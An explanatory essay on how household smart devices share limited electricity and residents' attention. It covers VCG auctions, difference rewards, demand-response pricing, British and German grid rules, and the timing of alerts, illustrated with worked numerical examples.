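### What the VCG payment charges

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism charges each device for the loss its presence causes the others. For a single item, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* gives the example of a bidder who offers 10 against a rival's 8, wins, and pays 8.

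With several devices, the arbiter first chooses the plan with the highest reported total. Device n then pays

pₙ = αₙ − (the other devices' reported value in the chosen plan)

where αₙ is the highest total the other devices could reach if device n were absent. With honest reports, the 9 kW home gives these payments:

| Device | Others' best total without it | Others' total in the chosen plan | Payment |
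|---|---|---|---|
| Heat pump | €0.80 | €0.70 | €0.10 |
| Water heater | €1.10 | €1.10 | €0 |
| Dishwasher | €1.40 | €1.40 | €0 |
| Car charger | €1.60 | €1.60 | €0 |

Without the heat pump, the best plan would run the charger and the dishwasher, for a total value of €0.80. With it, the other devices that run are the water heater and the dishwasher, for a total value of €0.70, so the heat pump pays the €0.10 difference. Removing the water heater or the dishwasher would not free enough power for the charger, so neither of them reduces the value the others get.

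If the charger reports €3.00, it wins, and the dishwasher runs at the same time, which is worth €0.20. Without the charger, the other devices would have received a total value of €1.60, so the charger pays the difference of €1.40 for an hour of charging that is worth only €0.60. It would have done better to report €0.60, even though it would have lost the auction.

The same holds for any device and any set of reports. After payment, device n is left with its own true value plus the others' reported value, minus αₙ. Its report cannot change αₙ, which depends only on the other devices. The arbiter chooses the plan with the highest reported total, so if n reports its true value, the arbiter also chooses the best plan for n. A false report may change the plan, but never to one that is better for n. The heat pump, for instance, pays €0.10 for any report above that amount and loses its place for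 any report below it.

Ausubel and Milgrom also show that, under mild conditions, this is the only payment rule under which honesty is always the best strategy, the plan is always the most valuable one, and losers pay nothing. Honesty can also be the best strategy without payments for some narrower decisions, such as choosing a room temperature by taking the median of the residents' preferences.

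The mechanism can also cover effects that several people share. *Economic Mechanism Design for Computerized Agents* (Varian, 1995) describes a version in which an agent's value may depend on everything the others receive. Suppose the home adds an agent for quiet, and the resident with the phone call values an hour without the dishwasher at €0.30. The best plan is then to run the heat pump and water heater, for a total value of €1.70 including the quiet. The quiet agent pays €0.20, the value of the wash it displaced. The same method could charge devices for interrupting people.

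### Two heaters that win for nothing

VCG protects against one device that misreports alone, but not against several that act together. Suppose a home has 6 kW to spare. A car charger needs all of it, and running it is worth €1.00. Two heaters need 3 kW each, and running each is worth €0.30. If all three devices report honestly, the charger runs and pays €0.60.

Now both heaters report €1.00, so together they appear to be worth €2.00 and run instead of the charger. If one heater were absent, the remaining devices could still get at most €1.00 of reported value, which the other heater already gets. Each heater therefore pays nothing, and the home gets €0.60 of real value instead of €1.00. Ausubel and Milgrom give a similar example with radio licences worth billions of dollars.

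One company could do this without collusion. If a water heater has two 3 kW elements, its software can register each as a separate device and overstate both values. An arbiter that identifies devices only by their network names would not detect this, although separate electricity meters on the circuits might help it do so.

According to Ausubel and Milgrom, these problems cannot occur when every bidder treats the items as substitutes, which roughly means that a bidder who gets fewer of some items does not want fewer of the others. A heater that can use any amount of power, with each extra kilowatt worth less than the last, meets this condition. The charger does not, because 3 kW is useless to it without the other 3 kW. Many household devices are like the charger, so these problems are relevant to homes.

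Another drawback of VCG is that payments can be very low or even zero when the items are valuable. Ausubel and Milgrom consider this decisive against most practical uses, but it matters much less in a home, because residents who divide up their own electricity don't need to raise revenue, unlike a government that sells radio licences.

### One purse pays for everything

The usual argument for VCG depends on each bidder losing something when it pays. In a home, the residents own all the devices and pay all the bills. If the charger owes €1.40 and the household's software collects it, the residents are paying themselves. The residents have still lost €0.80 in value because the wrong devices ran, and the charger's software is no worse off.

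*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) points out that the everyday meaning of "utility" may not apply to artificial agents. A program has preferences only in the sense that its choices follow a pattern. A charge changes that pattern only if the program's code or training takes it into account, or if the charge affects the people who write the program.

A manufacturer might respond to the charges if it had to pay them itself, or if reviewers published them. Neither is very likely when the charges are €0.10 an evening. Charges are more promising for software that learns, because its designers can subtract the payment from its reward. The designers would then need a reward that reflects each device's effect on the whole home.

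### Rewards for making a difference

A difference reward directly measures an agent's contribution by taking the total value of what happened and subtracting what the total would have been if that agent had done nothing and the others had acted the same. Wolpert and Tumer called it the "wonderful life utility" in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, because it compares the world with one in which the agent never existed. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) points out that game theorists call the same quantity a player's marginal contribution.

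Suppose the 9 kW home has no arbiter. Each agent switches its own device on or off, and if the total load exceeds 9 kW, the circuit breaker trips and the hour's value falls to zero. The heat pump, water heater and dishwasher are running, with a combined value of €1.60 for the hour, when the charger starts and trips the breaker.

| Agent | Reward if all share the total | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|
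| Car charger | €0 | −€1.60 |
| Heat pump | €0 | €0 |
| Water heater | €0 | €0 |
| Dishwasher | €0 | €0 |

When the breaker trips, a shared reward penalises every agent equally, so the heat pump may learn to stay off even though it did not cause the trip. The difference reward penalises only the charger. The heat pump gets zero because the other three devices need 12 kW and would have tripped the breaker anyway.

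In *Providing Effective Access to Shared Resources*, Airiau, Sen and colleagues compare a shared reward to paying every citizen according to the size of the national economy. Citizens paid this way could not tell which of their own actions had helped the economy. In the experiments, agents sent users' jobs to shared machines and observed only their own rewards. Difference rewards far outperformed the shared reward.

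They also criticise mechanism design for assuming that every agent already acts as well as it can, when a learning agent first has to discover what works. But difference rewards do not guarantee the best plan. If the charger and dishwasher are already running, for a total value of €0.80, the heat pump would get −€0.80 for starting, because that would trip the breaker. The charger gets €0.60 for staying on. No agent can improve the total by changing only its own action, so the home can stay at €0.80 indefinitely. VCG avoids this because the arbiter plans for all the devices at once.

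Energy researchers have used similar rewards for batteries. *Renewable energy integration and microgrid energy trading using multi-agent deep reinforcement learning* (2021) notes that a reward based on raw energy cost would penalise a battery's agent for high demand, which it can't control. Comparing the cost with what it would have been otherwise removes much of the noise caused by demand.

The calculation needs an outcome that did not happen, and an estimate of that outcome can be badly wrong. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) tested this with eight simulated firefighting agents. The simulator could replay one step of a fire with the same random events but without one agent's firefighting. Exact difference rewards from these replays lowered the burn score from 26.6% under a shared reward to 20.9%, where the score measures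 how much land burned and for how long.

Another group of agents learned from a neural network's estimates of each agent's contribution, but did no better than with the shared reward. The network predicted the team's overall results well, but the credit it assigned to individual actions was 9 to 42 times too large. Training devices in a home would involve the same difficulty. Software can easily recalculate whether a breaker would have tripped without the dishwasher, but it would need a good model of the house to work out how warm the bedroom would have been without the heat pump.

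Removing an agent can also change how the others behave. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) rewards language-model agents by comparing their joint result with and without one of them. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), in which one agent combines the findings of several others, warns that the difference then also measures how well the combining agent copes with a missing finding. For example, if a home coordinator correctly guessed the bedroom temperature when the bedroom thermostat was removed, the thermostat would seem useless.

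All these calculations also need a definition of the total, including how much warmth is worth relative to clean dishes. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) postpones that decision by estimating an agent's effect on each objective separately and then applying the preferences.

### Fixed budgets and checkable reports

Designers can make payments matter without real money by giving each device a fixed budget of credits. In 1968, Sutherland described an auction for time on a PDP-1 computer in which users with more important projects received more money to bid with. Ygge and Akkermans write that the users reportedly learned to bid sensibly. If the charger in the 9 kW home had credits worth €4.00 a week and kept reporting €3.00, it could pay €1.40 on two evenings, but the remaining €1.20 would be too little for a third.

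Budgets limit how often a device can exaggerate its needs, but they do not guarantee truthful bids. The proof that bidders in a VCG auction do best by bidding truthfully requires that unspent money be worth something to them, and leftover credits have no use at the end of the week. A charger that wasted its credits on Monday and Tuesday might also be unable to charge the car on Thursday, when the resident needs it. Somebody also has to decide how many credits each device gets, which amounts to ranking the residents' wishes.

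To certify the software directly, a testing body could run a charger in a laboratory and compare its reported needs with the battery's actual state. Certification would work better if devices reported physical facts instead of values. The charger would report the energy it needs and the departure time, and software under the residents' control would decide what charging now is worth. A meter can check some of those facts later. If a charger requests 30 kWh and stops after 10, its report was probably false. A software update could change the behaviour the testers approved, so occasional checks in the home would still be useful.

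The residents would still have to supply the values, and calculating VCG payments requires more accurate values than choosing a plan does. In the 9 kW home, the best plan stays the same unless charging is worth more than €1.40. But the heat pump would pay nothing if charging were worth €0.40, €0.10 if it were worth €0.60 and €0.30 if it were worth €0.80. Few people could say whether an hour of charging is worth €0.40, €0.60 or €0.80 to them.

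Accurate values would also be sensitive. Varian warns that a seller who learns the most a buyer would pay can charge exactly that. VCG prevents this within the auction, because an honest report does not raise the bidder's own payment. However, a company that runs the auction could still keep the reports and use them later, for example to set the price of the household's next electricity contract.

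## How the electricity grid's demands enter the home

In the 9 kW home, the devices compete only with one another. The companies that deliver and sell electricity also have an interest in when those devices run, because the cable and transformer that serve a street have limits too. Demand response is a change in a household's electricity use when the grid operator or a supplier requests it or changes the price. It adds another competing demand to the home, one the residents don't control.

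The grid's demands can enter the home by two routes, the first of which is a price that varies through the day. The survey *Game Theoretic Methods for the Smart Grid* (2012) gives the example of lower prices at night, which encourage households to move their consumption to hours when the grid is less loaded. Each device agent then decides for itself whether to wait for a lower price. The UK government's consultation paper *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025) estimates that drivers who charge at home typically save about £330 a year through smart charging.

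The alternative to a price is a direct limit or command, such as an instruction that a charger may draw no more than 4.2 kW for the next hour. A command gives the grid operator a predictable result, but it can override a plan that suited the home. With a price, the household decides, and the operator has to guess how many devices will respond.

### One cheap hour and a hundred cars

The guess can be badly wrong. Suppose 100 homes share a transformer, each with a car that needs one hour of charging at 7 kW. At a flat price, people plug in when they get home, and 25 cars charge in each hour between 18:00 and 22:00. The supplier then cuts the price from 30 to 10 cents per kWh between 01:00 and 02:00. Waiting saves each household €1.40, and nobody needs their car then.

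| Hour | Other use | Cars charging | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening, flat price | 100 kW | 25 | 275 kW |
| 01:00 to 02:00, flat price | 30 kW | 0 | 30 kW |
| Evening, with a cheap hour at night | 100 kW | 0 | 100 kW |
| 01:00 to 02:00, at the cheap price | 30 kW | 100 | 730 kW |

The new peak is more than two and a half times the old one, although every charger did what its owner would want. Leaving one car to charge in the evening would have cost its owner €1.40 and lowered the 730 kW peak by only 7 kW.

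In *Agent-Based Control for Decentralised Demand Side Management in the Smart Grid*, Ramchurn, Vytelingum and colleagues (2011) found the same effect in a simulation of 500 homes. Each home's agent minimised the cost of electricity plus a penalty for discomfort. For a washing machine, the penalty grew with each half-hour between the resident's chosen time and the time the machine ran. At a fixed price, demand had broad plateaus in the morning and evening. A two-rate tariff moved the peaks into the cheap hours. Prices that changed every half-hour followed the cost of generation more closely but produced new peaks, because all the agents received the same low price for the next half-hour and switched devices on together.

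### Taking turns to reschedule

One remedy is to make the price depend on what everybody else plans to do. Mohsenian-Rad, Wong and colleagues (2010) designed such a scheme in *Autonomous Demand-Side Management*. It assumes that supplying a total load L in a given hour costs

C(L) = aL² + bL + c

where a is positive, so each extra kilowatt-hour in a busy hour costs more than the one before. At the end of the day, the households split the total cost in proportion to how much electricity each used that day:

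household's bill = (its daily use ÷ everyone's daily use) × the day's total cost

The scheduler in each home has the combined load that the other homes plan for each hour. It selects the schedule that minimizes its own home's bill and shares the new hourly totals, and then another home's scheduler does the same. Game theorists call each of these choices a best response.

This example has two homes, two hours and a cost of L² cents. Each home needs 2 kWh for cooking and lighting, which must be used in hour 1, and 3 kWh for car charging, which can be used in either hour or split between them. At first, both cars charge in hour 1.

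| Step | Load in hour 1 | Load in hour 2 | Total cost | Each home's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 kWh | 0 kWh | 100 cents | 50 cents |
| Home A reschedules | 7 kWh | 3 kWh | 58 cents | 29 cents |
| Home B reschedules | 5 kWh | 5 kWh | 50 cents | 25 cents |

Home A moves all its charging to hour 2. Home B then moves only 2 of its 3 kWh, because moving the third would make hour 2 the busier hour. Neither home can now lower its bill by changing its own schedule, so they have reached a Nash equilibrium.

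Rescheduling changes when a household uses electricity but not how much, so its share of the total cost stays fixed and it can lower its bill only by lowering the total. Each move therefore lowers the total or leaves it unchanged, which is why the steps converge. Because the cost curve bends upwards, the homes end at the cheapest schedule overall, not just one that is cheaper than similar schedules. In the researchers' simulations, the scheme lowered the total cost, each household's bill and the ratio of peak to average demand.

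Taking turns matters because the loads can keep alternating if both homes reschedule at once. From the starting position, each home plans as if the other car will stay in hour 1, so both move all their charging to hour 2, and the loads become 4 kWh in hour 1 and 6 kWh in hour 2. Each home then moves 1 kWh back to even out the loads, but because both do so, the loads become 6 and 4. The next round returns them to 4 and 6, and the cycle repeats for as long as both homes move together.

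The bill also does rather little to reward flexibility. After home A's move, both homes pay 29 cents, although only A has changed anything. *Autonomous Demand Side Management Based on Energy Consumption Scheduling* (2013) studies a game with instantaneous load billing, in which a household pays for its share of each hour's load. Under this billing, A would pay 23 cents and B 35 after the move. This seems fairer to A, but the simple argument for convergence no longer applies, because a household can lower its own bill without lowering the total by the same amount.

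### Moving only part of the way

Taking turns is practical for a street, but not for 26 million homes. Ramchurn and colleagues let all the homes act on the same day and slowed down their reactions instead. If a washing machine's agent currently delays a load by d half-hours, and d* would be the best delay at tomorrow's predicted prices, the agent's new delay is

d + β(d* − d)

where β is between 0 and 1. With β at 0.1, an agent that would do best to wait ten half-hours waits only one on the first day. Heating follows a different rule. Each home draws up a new heating plan on any given day only with probability α, and otherwise keeps the old one.

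Moving only halfway to their best responses would stop the two homes from swapping between 4 and 6 kWh. Each would shift 0.5 kWh instead of 1, so the loads would become 5 and 5 kWh and neither home would have a reason to move again.

The main simulation had 5,000 homes. The researchers measured the load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand and equals 1 when demand is perfectly flat.

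| Heating plans revised per day | Load factor |
|---|---|
| Before the agents adapt | 0.60 |
| All homes (α = 1) | 0.55 on average |
| One home in twenty (α = 0.05) | About 0.76 |
| Estimated best possible | 0.76 |

Ramchurn and colleagues found that when homes replanned slowly, peak household demand fell by up to 17% and carbon emissions by up to 6%. When every home replanned every day, the result was worse than having no scheme at all. In a future scenario where 25% of homes had electric heating instead of 7%, the peak fell by 22%. The estimate of the best possible result is less certain than the rest, because the exact calculation ran out of memory beyond 75 homes and the researchers had to extrapolate from groups of 50 to 75.

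Slow adaptation also depends on conditions staying similar from day to day. At α = 0.05, a home makes a new heating plan once every 20 days on average. The simulation used the demand of a typical winter weekday, so the agents had plenty of time to settle. On a real grid, a single windy night with very cheap power would be over before most of them had reacted.

Suppliers can make the adjustment instead of the homes. Voice, Vytelingum and colleagues (2011), in *Decentralised Control of Micro-Storage in the Smart Grid*, propose an adaptive pricing scheme for home batteries. They prove that the supplier's prices and the responses of self-interested battery agents settle at an efficient equilibrium.

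### Britain's random start

British law uses a much simpler remedy. *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require a private charger to wait a random time of up to 600 seconds before it starts charging or changes its rate. The charger picks a new delay, to the nearest second, each time. It must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds, and the maximum must be adjustable over a network. The rules have applied to chargers sold for homes and workplaces since 30 June 2022, according to *Regulations*, the UK government's guide for sellers.

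In the street with 100 cars, the delay would replace a sudden jump of 700 kW at 01:00 with a rise of about 70 kW a minute. That gives power stations and network equipment time to respond. But it doesn't reduce the peak load on the transformer, which still reaches 730 kW by 01:10, when all the cars are charging. Even a 30-minute spread would not lower the peak if each car charges for an hour, since the last would start before the first had finished.

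The same law may create some of the crowding that the delay is meant to ease. It requires chargers to come with preset off-peak charging hours, which the owner can accept, change or remove on first use. If many owners accept preset hours that begin at the same time, their chargers will all be ready to start together.

Under the 2021 regulations, an owner can cancel the delay. Some companies took this to mean that a user could turn it off permanently, which the UK government calls a "global override". The government's draft replacement, *The Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026*, would prevent this. A resident who needs to charge at once could still cancel the delay, but it would return the next time the device is used. The draft would also extend the delay to home batteries and several kinds of electric heating, including most heat pumps, from 31 December 2027. The government planned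 to put the regulations before Parliament in the first half of 2026, and the 2021 regulations would end six months after ministers make the new ones.

A power cut can synchronise devices too, because everything that was running tries to restart when the supply returns. The government proposes that appliances resume at random times unless a person switches them on by hand. This would begin as voluntary guidance, which the government plans to make legally binding from 2029.

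BEAMA, a British manufacturers' association, wants the delay kept to a minimum. Citizens Advice, a consumer group, asks for clear explanations of delays and overrides, and is concerned about people who need predictable warmth or struggle with complicated controls. A resident who presses "start" and sees nothing happen for nine minutes may well think the charger is broken.

### Nine language models and two servers

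The random delay works because each charger draws its delay independently. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, tested how much this independence matters when the agents are language models. The resource was computing time on two simulated servers, but the problem resembles choosing between two hours of cheap electricity that have room for different numbers of charging cars.

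In the last round before a deadline, nine agents each had one job left. Server A could process six jobs and server B two, so the group could finish at most eight. Every agent received the same record showing that server A, which had been out of service, was working again. No agent could see the others' choices. The researchers then gave the agents either no number, the same number, or a different number each, with no instructions on how to use them.

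| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

The figures show the average number of jobs finished. A score of 6.00 generally means that all nine agents chose A, which turned three away while B stood idle. With Sol, a common number reduced the average. Every agent still chose A in 17 of the 24 groups, but in the other seven most agents switched to B together, so those groups finished only two to four jobs. Sol chose A about as often with different numbers (158 of 216 decisions) as with a common number (160), but different numbers spread the choices within each group.

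For Haiku and Luna, the numbers made little or no difference. Ezaki and colleagues also tried explicitly requiring agents to choose B if their number was below 0.22 and A otherwise. Sol and Haiku followed this rule exactly and finished 7.46 jobs on average, but the rule did not reliably help Luna. Using a few lines of ordinary code to draw a random delay would be more dependable than relying on a language model to use a number well.

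Prices and delays affect when many homes use electricity, but they do not determine which device inside a home should give way. A direct limit on the whole home's electricity use raises that question again.

### Germany's guaranteed minimum

Section 14a of Germany's energy law lets a local grid operator reduce the power that certain household devices draw when its network is at risk of overload. In return, the operator must connect new devices promptly and charge the household lower network fees, according to EWE NETZ (2024), one such operator. The scheme has been compulsory for new devices since 1 January 2024, and owners of older ones can choose to join.

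The Bundesnetzagentur's *Anlage 1 zum Beschluss BK6-22-300* (2023), an annex to a decision by the federal network regulator, covers private car chargers, heat pumps with their backup heaters, air conditioning and storage. Ovens, lights and dishwashers are exempt. A device must also be able to draw more than 4.2 kW. In examples from the German Energy Agency, dena (2024), each charger counts separately, so two 11 kW chargers are two controllable devices, but two 3.7 kW chargers are none, although together they can draw 7.4 kW. Heat pumps are added together, so two 5.3 kW heat pumps count as a single device.

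The operator may not cut a device off completely. A device that it controls directly keeps at least 4.2 kW. If a home energy manager (a coordinator for the controllable devices) receives the limit instead, the guaranteed minimum is a total for all of them:

P = 4.2 kW + (n − 1) × g × 4.2 kW

Here n is the number of controllable devices, and g is a factor that reflects how rarely they all need full power together. g is 0.8 for two devices and 0.75 for three, falling to 0.45 for nine or more. For a heat pump above 11 kW, 40% of its rated power replaces the first 4.2 kW.

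A home with an 11 kW charger and a 5 kW heat pump keeps 4.2 + 0.8 × 4.2 = 7.56 kW. That is less than the 8.4 kW it would keep under two separate limits, but the manager can divide the power freely between the two devices. The table shows the result if the manager serves the heat pump first.

| Evening | Heat pump needs | Left for the car, separate limits | Left for the car, shared limit |
|---|---|---|---|
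| Heating off | 0 kW | 4.2 kW | 7.56 kW |
| Mild | 3 kW | 4.2 kW | 4.56 kW |
| Cold | 5 kW | 4.2 kW, with the heat pump held to 4.2 kW | 2.56 kW |

On the cold evening, the shared limit keeps the house warmer but leaves less power for the car. The car may get nothing, because a charger that uses all three phases of the supply cannot normally run below about 4.1 kW. With 2.56 kW left, it must switch to one phase or stop. To keep it running on three phases, the manager would have to limit the heat pump to about 3.4 kW.

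The controllable devices can use the home's own solar power on top of the limit, because the rule counts only what they draw from the public network. If the panels still produce 2 kW and nothing else in the house uses it, the two devices can draw 9.56 kW between them.

The formula doesn't take into account what the residents want that evening. The grid operator sets the total, and a control box passes it on. According to SMA, a manufacturer of solar equipment, its energy manager receives the total from the box, so the installer doesn't have to enter the formula. The manager's settings then determine whether the car or the heating gets priority. If nobody has changed them since the installation, the manufacturer has in effect made that choice.

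A grid operator's right to control a device is of limited use if the operator's signal does not reach it. Technical standards were still unfinished in August 2025, when BDEW's *Empfehlungen zum Anschluss und Betrieb von steuerbaren Verbrauchseinrichtungen* (2025) gave the German energy industry interim recommendations.

### How devices describe their flexibility

To divide 7.56 kW well, the manager needs information about how much power each device can do without. S2, a European standard for messages between an energy manager and household devices, lets devices describe this in several ways. A washing machine can send a profile of the power it will use and its possible start times. A battery or hot water tank can report how full it is, how quickly each setting would fill it and how quickly it loses energy. A solar inverter can give the range within which the manager may limit its power. The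 manager then chooses a plan and sends instructions back.

These are mostly physical facts. The standard leaves it to whoever designs or configures the manager to decide what a hot shower is worth.

Under S2, a device can also reject an instruction or report that it is unavailable for control, for instance after a resident has pressed a button for immediate hot water.

Matter, the standard for connecting devices of different brands, gained energy functions in two updates in 2024. A device can publish a forecast of its power use, and an energy manager can send it a request to start later, pause or change its power, if the device supports this. Each request includes a reason, either local optimisation, such as using the home's solar power, or grid optimisation. The resident can opt a device out of either or both, and so could allow the dishwasher to be delayed to use solar power but not to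 help the grid.

An opt-out of this sort does not cancel the household's obligations to parties outside the home. If the German household opts its charger out and the car draws 7 kW during a grid limit, only 0.56 kW remains for the heat pump. The manager must then ignore the opt-out, give the heat pump too little power or exceed the limit. If the heat pump gets too little power, the resident left in a cold room may not be the one who wanted the car charged.

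### Locked thermostats in Colorado

The conflict over overrides became public in August 2022, when the utility Xcel Energy locked about 22,000 smart thermostats in Colorado for several hours during hot weather. The Denver television station KMGH reported that residents tried to turn up the cooling but could not. They had all joined a voluntary scheme that gave them a $100 credit for enrolling and $25 a year after that in return for letting Xcel adjust their thermostats when demand was high. Normally they could override the adjustment. Xcel said an energy emergency had led it to remove that option for the first time in the scheme's six years.

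Both sides had reasonable arguments. The customers had accepted payment for giving up some control, and a reduction that everyone can cancel is least reliable on the hottest days, when the grid needs it most. But people who have always been able to override a device will reasonably assume they still can, and a term in an enrolment agreement is little use to someone in a hot house with a baby or an illness. A lock also applies equally to all 22,000 homes, whereas an override lets the people who would suffer most drop out.

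Consent can be even less direct, since a driver may give an outside party a claim on a charger just by buying it. The charger manufacturer myenergi's *Smart charge point regulations explained* tells customers that their device "will be enrolled" in demand response, which a partner company, Axle Energy, manages. A charger providing this service skips the random delay because the grid needs a quick response.

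Britain's draft regulations would require chargers, home batteries and some heating appliances to let the user override flexibility services, which change when or how fast a device uses electricity. The devices would still have to refuse any command, from the grid or the user, that would endanger people or property. The draft excludes air-to-air heat pumps, a category that includes many air conditioners, so it would not prevent a lock like the one in Colorado. The UK government has separately proposed a licence for organisations that control appliances remotely.

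## How devices share the residents' attention

A charger that slows down to reduce load on the grid may have to send the driver a message that the car won't be full by morning. That message uses another shared resource, the residents' attention. Sending the message helps the charger do its job if somebody reads it, but it also interrupts the resident and makes every other message in the house a little easier to ignore.

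Suppose that when n messages arrive in a day, a resident reads each one with probability 1 − n/40. With 20 messages, the resident reads ten on average. A 21st message lowers the probability from 50% to 47.5%. Its sender gains an average of 0.475 readings, but the senders of the other 20 lose 0.5 between them, so the total falls. Every sender still gains by adding messages. At 30 a day, the resident reads only 7.5 on average and may miss a warning about a water leak among notes about rinse aid. Economists call a resource like the resident's attention a commons. Its users tend to overuse it because each gets the whole benefit of using more and bears only part of the harm.

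### Several agents and one listener

The Independent LifeStyle Assistant (I.L.S.A.), which the American company Honeywell developed in the early 2000s, had explicit rules for how its agents shared a resident's attention. It monitored an older person at home, whom *Achieving Global Coherence in Multi-Agent Caregiver Systems* (Wagner, 2002) calls Lois. Separate agents tracked Lois's medication, eating, falls and mobility, among other things, and any of them could ask to contact Lois or a caregiver at any moment. Without coordination, Lois might get calls a few minutes apart about pills, lunch, exercise and the oven. Worse, the system might call to remind Lois to take a nap when Lois had fallen and could not get up.

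The agents therefore sent their requests to a coordinator, which handled four classes of message differently.

| Message | Recipient | What the coordinator does |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Lois | Holds it until the end of a time interval T, then sends all waiting reminders together |
| Notification | A caregiver | Pools it in the same way and needs no reply |
| Alert, for a serious condition | Caregivers in turn | Sends it at once and goes down the list until someone accepts responsibility |
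| Alarm, for a threat to life | Several caregivers together | Sends it to all of them at once |

During an alarm, the coordinator refused all reminders for Lois and told the agents why. An agent could resend its request, and the coordinator accepted it once the alarm was over. The agent needed the reason to decide whether to try again in a minute or wait an hour.

Wagner does not specify the length of T. If Lois is awake for 16 hours a day, she would get at most 960 ÷ T pooled messages a day, with T in minutes. A reminder that arose at a random time would wait T/2 minutes on average. The third column assumes that the agents produce 20 reminders a day at random times.

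| Interval T | Most messages per day | Expected messages per day | Longest delay | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 64 | 17 | 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 32 | 15 | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 1 hour | 16 | 12 | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| 2 hours | 8 | 7 | 2 hours | 1 hour |

Pooling reminders over short intervals avoids few interruptions, because 20 reminders spread at random over a day seldom fall close together. Pooling helps more if reminders cluster, as those about pills and lunch might at noon. A single interval T suits some reminders better than others. Wagner expected delays to do little harm, which is reasonable for a lunch reminder, but one of Wagner's examples is a reminder that the oven may be on. With a two-hour interval, the oven could stay on for up to two more hours.

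Honeywell tried I.L.S.A. in the homes of eleven older people from March to July 2003. Ho, Kiff and colleagues report in *A Model of Trust and Reliance of Automation Technology for Older Users* that the participants "disliked intensely" the automated phone reminders about medication. The system called only when someone seemed to have missed a dose, so several people learned to avoid the calls by opening the pill container on time without taking a pill, for what the researchers considered legitimate reasons. One of them also used the system's record to check whether she had taken her pill, so she could have misled herself. Another participant complained about a reminder for a dose she had taken half an hour early, one minute outside the period that counted. Pooling would not have solved either problem, because a single unwelcome call was enough to cause it.

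### When a message justifies an interruption

A fixed interval treats every moment of the day alike. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, proposed comparing two expected costs for each message instead. They worked on email alerts at Microsoft, but the rule applies to any device. The expected cost of delay is

(minutes until the person would look anyway) × Σᵢ p(Hᵢ) × (loss per minute in class Hᵢ)

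where p(Hᵢ) is the probability that the message belongs to urgency class Hᵢ. The expected cost of interruption is

Σⱼ p(Fⱼ) × (cost of interrupting the person in state Fⱼ)

where each Fⱼ is a state of attention, such as talking on the phone. The system should send the alert now if the cost of delay is higher than the cost of interruption.

Suppose a freezer sensor reports an open door, and there is a 20% chance that it is right. An open door wastes 5 cents of food and electricity a minute, so the expected loss is 1 cent a minute. Interrupting the resident costs €1.00 during a phone call and 10 cents at other times.

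| Situation | Cost of delay | Cost of interruption | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident will be in the kitchen in 40 minutes, 30% chance of a call now | 40 cents | 37 cents | Alert |
| Same, but 50% chance of a call | 40 cents | 55 cents | Wait |
| Same as the first row, but in the kitchen in 20 minutes | 20 cents | 37 cents | Wait |
| Same as the first row, but 10% chance that the door is open | 20 cents | 37 cents | Wait |

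The rule also applies to grouped messages. If delaying each of three messages costs 15 cents, none of them justifies a 37-cent interruption on its own, so three devices applying the rule separately would send nothing. Delaying all three costs 45 cents, so a combined message is worth sending unless its greater length raises the cost of interruption above 45 cents.

As the table shows, modest errors in the estimates can reverse the decision. To estimate urgency, Horvitz and colleagues trained a classifier on about 1,500 emails, using clues such as the sender, future dates and phrases like "as soon as possible". In one test, its estimates had a correlation of 0.9 with one researcher's ratings of 200 emails. The correlation is strong, but the test covered only one person's inbox.

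How disruptive an interruption is depends on what the person is doing and how the message arrives. Horvitz and Apacible, in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, asked office workers how many dollars they would pay to avoid each kind of interruption. The workers also watched videos of themselves at work and marked when an interruption would have had a low, medium or high cost. Software then learned to predict these labels from computer activity, calendars, a microphone and a camera. In one example, a phone call had the highest expected cost and a small silent picture on the screen had the lowest. A freezer could therefore turn on a light on its door when a reading is doubtful and use a voice message only when the reading is likely to be correct.

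A similar system at home would need microphones and perhaps cameras in the living room. The residents may object to these more than to the interruptions, and the formula does not account for this objection.

### Waiting until someone is free

Many interruptions can wait for a better moment. In *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, Achloptas and Horvitz studied a policy that holds a message until the person is free or a time limit passes. They logged 4,803 busy spells among 113 office workers over three days. The average spell lasted 43 seconds, so a short wait would have avoided most of the interruptions.

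In their simplest model, a busy person has the same chance of becoming free in every minute. If busy spells last m minutes on average and an interruption costs c, a device should keep waiting as long as delay costs less than c/m per minute. For an interruption cost of €1.00 and 43-second spells, this limit is about €1.40 a minute, and few household messages are that urgent. Busy spells at home can be much longer, and for phone calls that average half an hour, the limit falls to 3.3 cents a minute. Delaying the alert about the doubtful freezer reading costs 1 cent a minute, so it should wait until the call ends. If a second sensor confirms that the door is open, delay costs 5 cents a minute and the alert should interrupt the call.

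In *Hello There! Is Now a Good Time to Talk?*, Cha, Kim and colleagues (2020) studied when people at home are willing to talk by putting a speaking device for a week in 20 university dormitory rooms, each shared by two students. About every 20 minutes, the device asked whether it was a good time to talk, and the students answered yes or no and described what they were doing. They answered yes in 53% of 3,500 cases.

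| Activity | Answered yes |
|---|---|
| Just back from outside | 98% |
| Using the internet or a phone | 92% |
| Laundry or cleaning | 85% |
| Watching videos | 72% |
| About to leave the building | 37% |
| Working or studying | 21% |
| Preparing to sleep | 11% |

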